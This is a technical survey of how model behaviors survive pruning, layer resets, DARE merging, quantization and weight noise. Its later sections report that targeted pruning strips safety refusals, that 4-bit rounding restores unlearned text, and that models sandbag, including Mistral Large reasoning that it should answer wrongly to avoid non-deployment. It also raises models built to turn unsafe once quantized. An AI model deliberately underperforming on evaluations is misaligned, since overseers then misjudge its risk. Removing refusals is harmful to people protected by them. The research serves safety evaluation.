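Both mechanisms work the same way whether or not the resulting state is wanted. For example, the mistaken refusal to explain why the sky is blue persisted. A push from refusal into compliance might also persist, but Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated only a push from compliance into refusal. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance to steering could protect a model from attackers but could also obstruct developers who steer it for safety.

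The restarts that McKenzie and colleagues measured also depended on a visible mismatch between question and answer. A steered answer that is dishonest but on topic may not trigger a restart. The researchers leave steering toward harmful or dishonest behavior to future work.

This kind of correction protects a disposition best when the weights are intact and only the activations are noisy. The weights create the basins, so rounding the weights or training them further can move the basins' boundaries as well as push activations toward those boundaries.

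## How much of a network can be pruned or reset before a behavior is lost

Pruning and partial resets damage a network's weights, so they affect every input and token. Without further training, any behavior that survives must rely on the remaining weights. How much a network can lose varies enormously. Researchers have discarded 99% of the changes that fine-tuning made to a large model with little effect on its performance, but removing a single well-chosen weight can leave a model unable to write text.

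### Removing weights, heads and layers

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold to zero. This can remove weights that matter, because a weight's effect also depends on its input. A weight of 0.01 with an input of 200 contributes 2 to the next sum, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1 contributes 0.5. Newer methods such as Wanda therefore also consider the typical size of each input, which they measure by running the model on sample text.

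Removing scattered weights does not change the network's layout. The model becomes smaller and faster when whole heads or layers are removed, but this discards useful weights along with useless ones. When engineers remove a layer from a transformer, the residual stream passes to the next layer unchanged.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave an early measure of how many attention heads a transformer can do without. One of their models translated English into French and had 96 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They removed each of these heads on its own, leaving the others in place. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it.

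They then removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those whose output had the least influence on the loss. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT about 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Although 88 of the translation model's 96 encoder heads looked dispensable when removed one at a time, the model could not lose most of its heads at once.

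Some layers also needed several heads much more than others. Michel and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. In most layers, the best head alone was enough, but keeping only one head in the last layer that passes information from the English sentence to the French one lowered the score by 13.56 points.

In a smaller translation model, the difference between important and unimportant heads developed during training. In the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth pass onward, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score.

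### Which abilities fail first in current models

Multiple-choice tests can understate the damage that pruning does to a model. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that language models keep over 80% of their accuracy on such tests after losing 20% to 25% of their layers. They tested generative reasoning in chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, layer pruning reduced Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9% and Qwen's from 89.4% to 2.1%. Retraining recovered part of the loss.

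One reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice test only compares the scores of a few given answers, while a math problem requires the model to write out a solution. Small errors add up over the steps of that solution, as they do for an agent on a long task.

But pruning also damaged the individual steps. Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. After they removed a quarter of the layers, accuracy averaged 29% across three model families. The answers were all single digits, so guessing would have scored about 10%. One pruned model, asked how many eggs a flock of chickens lays in a week, chose the right operations but miscalculated 32 × 6 as 364 and 364 × 7 as 2448.

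Programming got worse in a similar way. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in its code, and one unmatched bracket is enough to stop a program from running. Removing a single layer affected summaries of news articles much less. A summary is still usable with an odd word in it, and writing one doesn't depend on exact calculation or on keeping track of open brackets.

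*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) also reports that performance fell more sharply as competing methods for choosing layers removed more of the model, particularly on reasoning-focused tests. Its own method, which accounts for dependencies between layers, did at least as well as methods that rank layers separately.

Pruned models can also lose the ability to stop writing. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, including versions of DeepSeek-R1. After researchers removed individual weights without retraining, these models repeated themselves, failed to commit to an answer and kept writing, sometimes after reaching the right result. The researchers allowed up to 16,384 tokens and counted a response as correct only if it committed to a final answer. A low score may therefore reflect a loss of reasoning ability, a failure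 to stop, or both.

Shrestha and colleagues found that pruning can damage a model's writing without lowering its test scores, and vice versa. Without layer 24, Mistral often rambled after giving a valid answer, but its test scores didn't fall. Some removals sharply lowered Qwen's and Llama's math and coding scores but left their writing largely fluent. How well a pruned model writes is therefore poor evidence of whether it has kept a particular ability.

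### Layers that had little to do

A model can survive the loss of a layer that has no backup if that layer contributed little. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the small contribution of many deep layers to the way most current models rescale each layer's input but not the residual stream, the running total to which the layer adds its output. The total therefore grows with depth, and each new contribution changes it less.

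For example, a layer that adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a residual stream of length 2 turns the stream by about 27°. If the stream has grown to a length of 20, the same addition turns it by only about 3°. Removing the layer in the second case would do little harm even if nothing else in the network could do its job.

Common pruning methods deliberately target such layers. One method that Shrestha and colleagues used, Block Influence, removes the layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input. A model that still works after this pruning has shown passive tolerance but not necessarily redundancy.

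A layer that does little on one task may still be essential on another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late one made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly. But Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layers near the middle of the chat version of the same model substantially reduced its accuracy in simple arithmetic.

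### Weights that a network cannot do without

A few weights can matter more than thousands of others. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to generate text. Such a weight produces an unusually large activation early in the network, which the residual stream carries through the later layers. Super weights are an extreme case of shared failure, because backups in those layers would help little, however many there were, if they all relied on this activation.

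Other weights seem to matter mainly for one kind of behavior. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that chat models need to refuse harmful requests but do not need for ordinary tasks. They scored every weight for its importance on both kinds of text and selected those that ranked high only for safety, about 3% of the total. Removing these weights made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, with little effect on their general usefulness.

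This shows that safety behavior can be easier to remove than general ability, but the behavior may still be redundant. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is 210 million, which is enough to hold many copies of a function. If all the copies looked important on the safety examples, the selection would include them all, and pruning them together would remove the behavior despite the redundancy.

Protecting the weights a behavior depends on is not always enough to preserve it. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could still undo the models' safety training even when they limited how much the critical weights could change. Presumably, changes to other weights can make a model comply without altering the ones it uses to refuse.

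### Resetting a layer to its starting values

Pruning sets weights to zero, but an experimenter can also reset them to earlier values. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) compared two ways of replacing one layer's weights in trained image classifiers, without retraining and with all other layers left unchanged. The first returned the layer to the random values it had before training. The second gave it new random values drawn in the same way.

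The first experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's values with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its initial values was also very harmful, but resetting any one of the later layers did little harm. The initial values were random too, and neither set contained information about digits, so such information cannot explain why the later layers worked with their initial values but not with new ones.

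The difference must come from the fit between a layer and its neighbors. The other layers adjusted to the layer's original random values from the first step of training, and they have never encountered the fresh ones. A simple example has two weights in a row, whose product should be 1. The first weight starts at −0.5 and moves to −0.6 during training, while the second learns to be −1.67:

- Trained value: −0.6 × −1.67 ≈ 1.00
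- Initial value put back: −0.5 × −1.67 ≈ 0.83
- Fresh random value of 0.5: 0.5 × −1.67 ≈ −0.83

The initial value preserves most of the signal, while the fresh value, which is the same size, reverses it. In a layer with hundreds of units, freshly drawn values have practically no chance of producing the output that the next layer was trained to receive from each unit.

Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between how far training had moved a layer's weights and how well the layer tolerated a reset. Training can evidently change a layer a good deal in ways that the task doesn't require.

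Tolerance also depended on how much spare capacity the network had. Later layers coped better with a reset when the network was wider and worse when the images were harder to classify. For ResNets, Zhang and colleagues reset one block at a time and averaged the resulting error rates. They left out the first block of each stage, where the size of the representation changes, because these blocks are often critical:

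| Network | Images | Error when intact | Average error with one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

The deeper network lost less on both sets of images, and both networks lost more on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many categories as CIFAR10.

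In ResNets, the blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial values also tolerated being reset to fresh random ones. Like the layers of a transformer, these blocks add their output to a running total, so a poorly matched block adds some noise but the rest of the signal bypasses it. In the digit network, the whole signal had to pass through the layer, so a mismatch corrupted all of it. The harm from fresh random values therefore depends on the network's design as well as the fit between layers.

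Random layers can be useful if the layers around them are trained with them in place. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet152 on ImageNet with most of its blocks frozen at their random initial values. It reached an error rate of 35.75%, compared with 41.50% for a network trained without those blocks. A reset layer may therefore still contribute to a network's performance, even though its own weights contain nothing learned.

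When Zhang and colleagues reset all the layers that had each tolerated a reset alone, the network often failed. They could return about half the layers to their initial values with much less harm by resetting every other layer instead. This may be because each intact layer between two reset ones can still process enough of its input to pass on a usable signal. If so, testing layers one at a time greatly overestimates how much of a network is dispensable.

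In some of the training setups, resetting a layer to its state after the first pass through the data did more harm than resetting it to its state before training. In one such case, on CIFAR10, the weights were further from their starting point after the first pass than at the end of training, so they had apparently moved away and then partly come back.

### The same test on agents and fine-tuned models

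Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, reset layers in agents that had learned by trial and error to move a simulated robot arm to a target. The agents had two layers for processing the camera image, a general-purpose layer, a recurrent layer that carries information from one moment to the next, and an output layer. As in the image classifiers, later layers could generally be reset to their values from early in training with little harm to performance. In nearly all the agents, the recurrent layer could even be reset to its original random values.

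A second experiment showed that the agents did use their recurrent layer, although the first had suggested otherwise. When Dai and colleagues held the layer's state constant at its average value, so that it could no longer carry information forward, agents that had trained with constantly changing colors and textures did much worse. With one robot arm, the success rate of those that received joint positions as well as camera images fell from 99% to 75%. With the other arm, the success rate of those that relied on the camera alone fell from 98% to 66%. Agents that had trained with fixed visuals lost at most 8 percentage points.

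The agents trained on varied visuals therefore needed the recurrent layer, but its random starting weights often worked well enough. Resetting a layer removes only what training added, while ablating it removes the layer's function, so surviving a reset is weak evidence that a behavior would survive an ablation.

In a fine-tuned model, each layer's starting values are pretrained weights that already do something useful, rather than random ones. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, fine-tuned image models on medical scans and photographs, then reset one layer at a time to its pretrained weights. Few layers were critical, especially in vision transformers. In ResNet50, resetting the final classification layers hurt performance, as did resetting some layers where the scale of the representation changes.

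For comparison, Matsoukas and colleagues trained models from random starting weights with the same averages and spreads as the pretrained ones. Resetting layers to their starting values generally reduced accuracy more in these models than in the pretrained ones. Pretrained values can thus be good replacements because the model already depends on much of what they encode. But when a reset leaves accuracy intact, fine-tuning may also have added little in that layer.

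### Dropping most of what fine-tuning changed

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, reset individual weights throughout fine-tuned language models. They first subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones, which gave the change δ that fine-tuning had made to each weight. The method, called DARE, then has three steps:

1. Set each change to zero with probability p, at random.
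2. Multiply the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p).
3. Add the result to the pretrained weights.

With p = 0.9, nine in ten weights return to their pretrained values, and the changes fine-tuning made to the rest are multiplied by ten. This generally had little effect on the performance of models fine-tuned for math, programming or following instructions. More weights could be reset in larger models. A math model with 70 billion weights still performed well at p = 0.99, but versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed.

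The fine-tuned behavior survives because the random losses and the rescaling balance out on average. Fine-tuning changes the input to a unit by the sum of many terms δ_j x_j, where x_j is the activation that the weight multiplies. After DARE, the average of each term is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ_j x_j / (1 − p) = δ_j x_j

so the average of the sum is also unchanged. Yu and colleagues base their explanation on this average. But a developer uses only one random selection, so the result also has to be close to the average. The variance has the same form as in dropout:

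variance = p/(1 − p) × Σ δ_j² x_j²

If n terms are equal, the typical error as a fraction of their total is √(p/((1 − p) × n)). With 4,096 terms, this is about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. Terms that partly cancel would give a larger relative error, because the total shrinks while the variance doesn't. Larger models add up more terms, which may be one reason they tolerate a higher p.

The behavior survives without a spare copy of each change because the model spreads the effect of fine-tuning over so many small changes that a random tenth of them, suitably scaled up, can make up for the loss of the rest. Without this rescaling, only about a tenth of the effect would remain. In a 7-billion-weight math model, Yu and colleagues compared internal vectors before and after dropping 90% of the changes. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it.

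The rescaling works only when the changes to keep are chosen at random. Yu and colleagues also tried keeping the largest changes, as magnitude pruning would, and this usually gave worse results than DARE. Rescaling the largest changes was worse still. With 70% of the changes removed, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 46.70% to 0.37%, probably because rescaling exaggerates their effect. If the largest 30% of the changes produce 70% of the total effect, multiplying them by 1/0.3 raises their effect to 233% of the original total.

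DARE also fails if the replacement values come from the wrong model. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is a version of Llama 2 trained further on a large amount of code. Most of WizardCoder's weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues reset 10% of the weights to their Llama 2 values, the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.41% to zero.

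The variance formula explains why dropping such a small share can do so much damage. The typical error is proportional to the size of the changes and to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share dropped. Changes of 0.01 are 50 times as large as changes of 0.0002, so dropping 10% of the larger ones produces an error between five and six times that of dropping 90% of the smaller ones.

Replacing weights with zero can be just as destructive. When Yu and colleagues randomly dropped 10% of the complete weights of a 13-billion-weight math model, rather than dropping changes made by fine-tuning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.22% to 0.38%. They conclude that the model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning only unlocks it. That may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence, because random damage to the complete weights would disrupt almost everything the model does, including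 anything it learned in fine-tuning.

### What decides whether a behavior survives

Random and targeted damage can have very different effects even when they remove the same number of weights. Suppose a behavior depends on 3% of a model's weights. Randomly removing 3% of all weights would remove only about 3% of those the behavior needs, whereas targeted removal could remove all of them. A behavior that survives noise or ordinary pruning may therefore still be easy to remove deliberately.

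Replacing weights with values that fit the rest of the network keeps it working, but doesn't necessarily preserve what training added. If a developer returned every weight of a chat model to its pretrained value, the weights would fit together perfectly and the model would write fluently, but it would lose any disposition that came only from fine-tuning. This loss would hardly show in tests of general ability. DARE removes some of the weight changes made by fine-tuning, but preserves the fine-tuned behavior because it enlarges the remaining changes to compensate.

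Pruning can also remove rare behaviors because pruning methods usually measure importance on ordinary text. Suppose a layer barely changes its input on most texts, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between input and output, but changes it substantially on one text in 10,000, where the similarity is 0.50. The average is still 0.98995, so the layer appears to do almost nothing. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen texts would have only about a 10% chance of including one where the layer matters.

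Michel and colleagues found that the attention heads that mattered most on one set of sentences also tended to matter on a different kind of text. But both sets tested the same task, so we can infer little from this about a behavior that appears only in unusual situations.

A rare behavior could also be fragile under random dropping if it depends on few weights. By the formula for equal terms, dropping 90% of the changes produces a typical error of 5% when 4,096 changes contribute to the behavior, but 95% when only ten contribute. The math, programming and instruction-following tests that Yu and colleagues used require the fine-tuned behavior on nearly every question, so they would not reveal the loss of a rare one.

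## Why rounding or noise can bring back suppressed behavior

Rounding a model's weights, known as quantization, can bring back text that a developer had trained the model to forget, without any further training. Adding random noise to the weights can also raise the test scores of a model that someone has made to underperform. Rounding may cancel the small weight changes that caused the suppression, or the suppression may be more fragile than the ability it hides, so many kinds of disturbance break it first.

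### How rounding cancels a small change

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe a simple kind of quantization, which rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N − 1)

N is the number of bits, and all the weights in a block share one step. If the largest weight in a block is 0.16, the step is 0.16/8 = 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.16/128 = 0.00125 at 8 bits. Suppose that unlearning moved one weight in this block from 0.046 to 0.047:

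| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| 8 bits | 0.04625 | 0.0475 |
| 4 bits | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Rounding to 4 bits erases the change in most weights. The change is only 5% of a rounding step, so it alters a weight's rounded value only if the weight started within that distance of a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about 95% of them round to the same value as before. At 8 bits, the step is 16 times smaller, so the same change is 80% of a step and only about 20% of the weights keep their rounded value.

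Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning typically changes a model's weights very little, for two reasons. It uses a low learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training. The highest rate in one common benchmark is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate in the original training of Llama 3 8B. Most methods also penalize damage to knowledge the model should keep. After rounding, the unlearned model therefore has nearly the same weights as the original model, which still retains the text. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that unlearning spreads the changes thinly over all the weights.

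### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text to forget, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Three methods use gradient ascent, and three use negative preference optimization, which treats the text as an example of an answer to avoid. They tested each approach alone, with added training on material the model should keep, and with a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on that material.

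The most striking case was gradient ascent with the penalty on changed predictions, applied to the novels. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the book:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

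Unlearning cut the score to 13% of the original. At 4 bits, it rose again to about 89% of what the original model scores at the same precision. The model that had been fine-tuned without the novels did not improve, so rounding doesn't create knowledge of the text. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 23.8 instead of 13.0 for the same unlearning method, so the starting point is less certain than the recovery.)

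Across the methods with a safeguard, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. At 8 bits, they performed much as they did at full precision. Two 4-bit quantizers that use sample text to reduce rounding errors gave nearly the same results on the news articles as simple rounding.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a lower figure for the news articles, a rise from about 13% to 54%. The difference seems to come from comparing the quantized unlearned models with the original model at full precision. The percentages match the average of Zhang and colleagues' continuation scores for the four methods with a safeguard, divided by the original model's full-precision score of 58.4. But quantizing the original model to 4 bits lowers its score to 34.2. The quantized unlearned models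 average 92% of that score, so at 4 bits the unlearning has almost no effect.

Quantization also reversed the side effects of unlearning. Unlearning by gradient ascent, combined with training on the material the model was meant to keep, had lowered its score on questions about that material from 55.2 to 34.2. When quantized to 4 bits, the unlearned model scored 47.7, almost the same as the original model's 48.2 at 4 bits.

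After negative preference optimization without a safeguard, the model scored zero on both the news articles it was meant to forget and the material it was meant to keep. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised its score on the material to keep to 27.9. Random changes to the weights would be unlikely to repair a broken model, so this is good evidence that rounding moved them back toward their original values. After gradient ascent without a safeguard, the model still scored zero at 4 bits, presumably because the weights had changed too much for rounding to undo.

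### Why erased changes are not a full explanation

Weight changes smaller than the rounding step can survive rounding, although Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the step to do so. This leaves a gap in the explanation. A weight close to a boundary can cross it after a tiny change, and its rounded value then moves by a whole step. If 100 weights each change by 5% of a step, about 95 keep their rounded value and about five move by a whole step, which is 20 times the original change. The total shift is about the same as if all 100 had moved by the original amount.

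Rounding away 95% of the weight changes made by unlearning should not be enough to undo it. This objection and the calculation that follows are an independent check, not a result from the papers. If a change is a fraction f of the rounding step Δ, the rounded weight moves by Δ with probability f and otherwise stays the same, so the average shift is f × Δ, which equals the original change. DARE relies on the same principle, and it preserved a large model's fine-tuned abilities even with 99% of the changes dropped.

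What rounding adds is noise. For n equal changes that all push a unit's input in the same direction, the typical error as a fraction of their total effect is

√((1 − f) / (f × n))

With f = 0.05 and 4,096 changes, this is only 7%. Real unlearning changes are much smaller, however. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured them in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that had unlearned the news articles. The average change was about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not changed at all. Using one step size for the whole model, they also counted how many weights kept the same rounded value. The noise in the last column comes from the formula above, with 4,096 changes:

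| Case | Average change, as a share of a step | Weights with the same rounded value | Noise, relative to the intended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 4 bits | 5% | 95% | 7% |
| Llama 2, 8 bits | 0.18% | 99.2% | 37% |
| Llama 2, 4 bits | 0.011% | 100.0% | 148% |

At 8 bits, the intended shift is larger than the noise, but at 4 bits the noise is much larger than the shift. This could explain why Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting survives at 8 bits, even though about 99% of the weights round back to their old values there too. The share of weights that round back therefore doesn't reliably predict whether unlearning survives.

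The agreement is only suggestive. More weights changed their rounded value at 8 bits than expected from an even spread. If changes partly cancel, the noise would be relatively larger. Quantizers that choose a separate step size for each small block of weights usually have finer steps than those that use one step size for the whole model, which would make the noise smaller.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* proposes a rival explanation. It treats rounding as a limited change to the weights and argues that unlearning often holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights. A small change that moves the weights out of that region can restore the knowledge, even if they do not return to their earlier values.

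Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding errors to an unlearned model could separate the two explanations. Adding the same noise to the original and unlearned models leaves the difference between their weights intact, whereas 4-bit rounding removes most of it. If noise restored as much text as rounding does, the suppression must be fragile. If only rounding restored the text, it must do so by erasing the weight changes made during unlearning.

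Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that rounding erased the changes made by the unlearning methods they tested, because the side effects of unlearning disappeared along with the forgetting. But rounding does not erase everything fine-tuning adds. The original model had also been fine-tuned on the novels, and it still reproduced most of the text at 4 bits. The changes that taught the model the text must have been larger than the ones that suppressed it, or more robust to rounding for some other reason.

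### Unlearning that survives rounding

If rounding brings back forgotten text mainly by erasing small weight changes, larger changes should last. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate and changing only the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text. Gradient ascent with the prediction penalty then scored 16.6 on the novels at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. Without the modification, it scored 75.6 at 4 bits.

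At 4 bits, the modified model scored 35.5 instead of 51.3 on the material it should have kept. With gradient ascent and training on material to keep, the modification lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, although general knowledge improved.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates larger changes in a few layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, this increased the share of changed weights that moved by at least half a 4-bit step. That measure misses some changes that survive rounding, because a smaller change can also move a weight across a rounding boundary. Still, the result shows that unlearning doesn't have to be spread over the whole network.

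*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of unlearning that survives rounding. The method changes only one matrix in the MLPs of a few selected layers. It pushes the internal vectors for the unwanted knowledge away from their original positions and filters out the parts of each weight change that would disturb knowledge the model should keep. On the novels, the continuation score was 0.05 at full precision and 1.56 at 4 bits.

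Fang and colleagues also tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Before unlearning, the models averaged 49% to 56% on its biology and cybersecurity questions. Afterward they scored 26% to 28%, and quantizing them to 4 bits did not raise any of these scores.

Quantization reduced the models' general ability. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.6% to 52.9% on a broad knowledge test. But this loss is too small to hide a return of the hazardous knowledge, since the original Llama scored 48.8% on WMDP.

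The reason the forgetting survives is less clear. Concentrating the changes in a few matrices may make them large enough to push weights across rounding boundaries. Alternatively, moving the internal vectors may damage the knowledge itself more than training the model not to produce certain words does. Counting the weights that cross a boundary would test only the first possibility.

The evidence from QUAIL is much weaker. Mishra and Mehreen added a penalty that applies whenever the unlearned model's logits on the forgotten text differ from the original model's by less than a set margin. They argue that a large enough difference in logits requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding. That doesn't follow, because many small weight changes can add up. For example, if every input is 4, changing 4,096 weights by 0.00003 in the same direction shifts the weighted sum by about 0.5, although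 each change is a tiny fraction of a 4-bit step.

Mishra and Mehreen's results on the news articles don't support their conclusion that their method preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Without the penalty, the continuation score rose from 0 at full precision to 24.4 at 4 bits. With the penalty, every version scored between 24.2 and 37.0 at 4 bits, while the quantized original scored 36.2. The versions whose scores changed little had not forgotten much before quantization.

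### Hidden abilities that reappear under noise

Random noise cannot systematically pull weights back to their earlier values, so if it also restores suppressed abilities, rounding weights back to those values cannot be the only cause. Tice, Kreer and colleagues tested noise on models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below their ability on a test (*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, 2024). Companies and governments use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless.

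The researchers studied three kinds of sandbagging. In most experiments, they told the model to answer incorrectly. Two other models had been fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In the third setting, Mistral Large was told to do its best on a math test, but then read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well.

To disturb a model, Tice and colleagues added random numbers with an average of zero to its weights. They raised the standard deviation of this noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drawing new noise each time, and usually repeated the whole sweep five times. The improvement ratio is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise, so a rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5. These are some of the results:

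| Model and test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio when not sandbagging | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, general knowledge | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, math problems | Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 5.00 |
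| Mistral Large, math problems | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratios of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it are hard to compare across models. A model that already scores 90% cannot have a ratio above 1.11, so normal models have low ratios partly because they have little room to improve. Sandbagging models can also score worse than random guessing. Phi-3-medium's ratio implies an accuracy below 10% without noise, while random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%. If it started at 2.5%, noise could raise its accuracy tenfold just by making it answer at random.

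The math results are better evidence, because guessing rarely solves a math problem. On a set of 30 problems, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the noisy versions. Without noise, the model sometimes wrote that it should answer incorrectly to avoid exceeding the threshold in the note. Neither version with a perfect score mentioned this incentive. The noise may have disrupted the model's response to the note rather than a suppression trained into its weights. The fine-tuned models are therefore closer to unlearning.

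Tice and colleagues suggest that noise often disrupts a model's underperformance while leaving much of its ability intact. Their measurements show that the two can fail separately, but not that the underperformance is usually more fragile, because the ratio uses only the best result from many attempts.

Suppose the ability and the suppression are equally robust, and each survives a given amount of noise with probability 0.8, independently of the other. A random draw then breaks the suppression but leaves the ability intact with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of this happening at least once in five draws is 58%. In the experiments, the best accuracy kept rising as the researchers tried up to 100 draws at a single noise level. A direct comparison of fragility would require reporting how often each fails across all the draws.

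### A harder test of sandbagging

Adding noise worked much less well in an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team fine-tuned five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed unless they received a password. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models. The researchers tested noise only after the game, when they already knew which models these were.

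The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they performed well. A model that starts at 50% would reach 54.7% in the first case and 51.9% in the second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the results varied too much to identify sandbagging reliably. Performance often rose even after the researchers supplied the password, which removed the reason for sandbagging.

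Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise can sometimes identify tasks on which a model could do better, but cannot show whether the model is underperforming deliberately (sandbagging). An ordinary model may also underperform, for instance because it handles a test's format badly. A rise in accuracy under noise is therefore a reason to investigate, but is not by itself evidence of sandbagging. Further training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some normal models.

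Models that had only been told to underperform reacted much more strongly, with a ratio of about 2. Following an instruction may be easier to disrupt than a trained habit. But the password-protected models that Tice and colleagues tested had been trained to underperform and still had ratios of 3 to 5, so training alone doesn't make underperformance robust. Size could matter, because those models had 7 billion weights and the sandbagging models in the game had 70 billion. The training method could also matter, because one of the game's models had learned to reproduce a weaker model's output probabilities.

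### What this implies for refusals

Suppressed behavior returns when rounding or noise breaks the suppression before it breaks the ability. This rule also accounts for cases where the behavior does not return. Fine rounding may leave the suppression in place, while strong noise destroys the ability too. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, models became incoherent when the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01. The rule does not predict whether the suppression or the ability will break first in a given model.

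Refusal training resembles unlearning in that the model can often still produce the harmful answer it declines to give. Rounding or noise could therefore weaken refusals. The experiments on unlearning and sandbagging don't establish how often this happens, because they measured knowledge and test performance. The pruning experiment by Wei and colleagues doesn't establish it either, because they chose which weights to remove based on their importance to safety.

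Refusals may hold up better than unlearning, since refusal training need not keep its weight changes as small, and instruction-following survived when DARE randomly dropped most of the changes made by fine-tuning. Noise that disrupts the detection of harmful requests may make the model comply with them, but it could also make the model mistake harmless requests for harmful ones and refuse. The wider the loss basin around the safety behavior, the further the weights can move before that behavior fails.

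Even a small drop in the refusal rate could matter. If quantization lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 90%, the model answers 100 out of 1,000 instead of 50, although a test of general ability might show almost no change. The answers may also become less usable. If 90% of them were usable before quantization and only 60% are afterward, the number of usable harmful answers rises from 45 to 60 rather than doubling, so a test should measure the quality of the answers as well as the refusal rate.

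A developer could also deliberately build a model that behaves safely until someone quantizes it. So safety tests at full precision are weak evidence about a 4-bit version, which needs its own tests before release.

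## How a lost function grows back when training resumes

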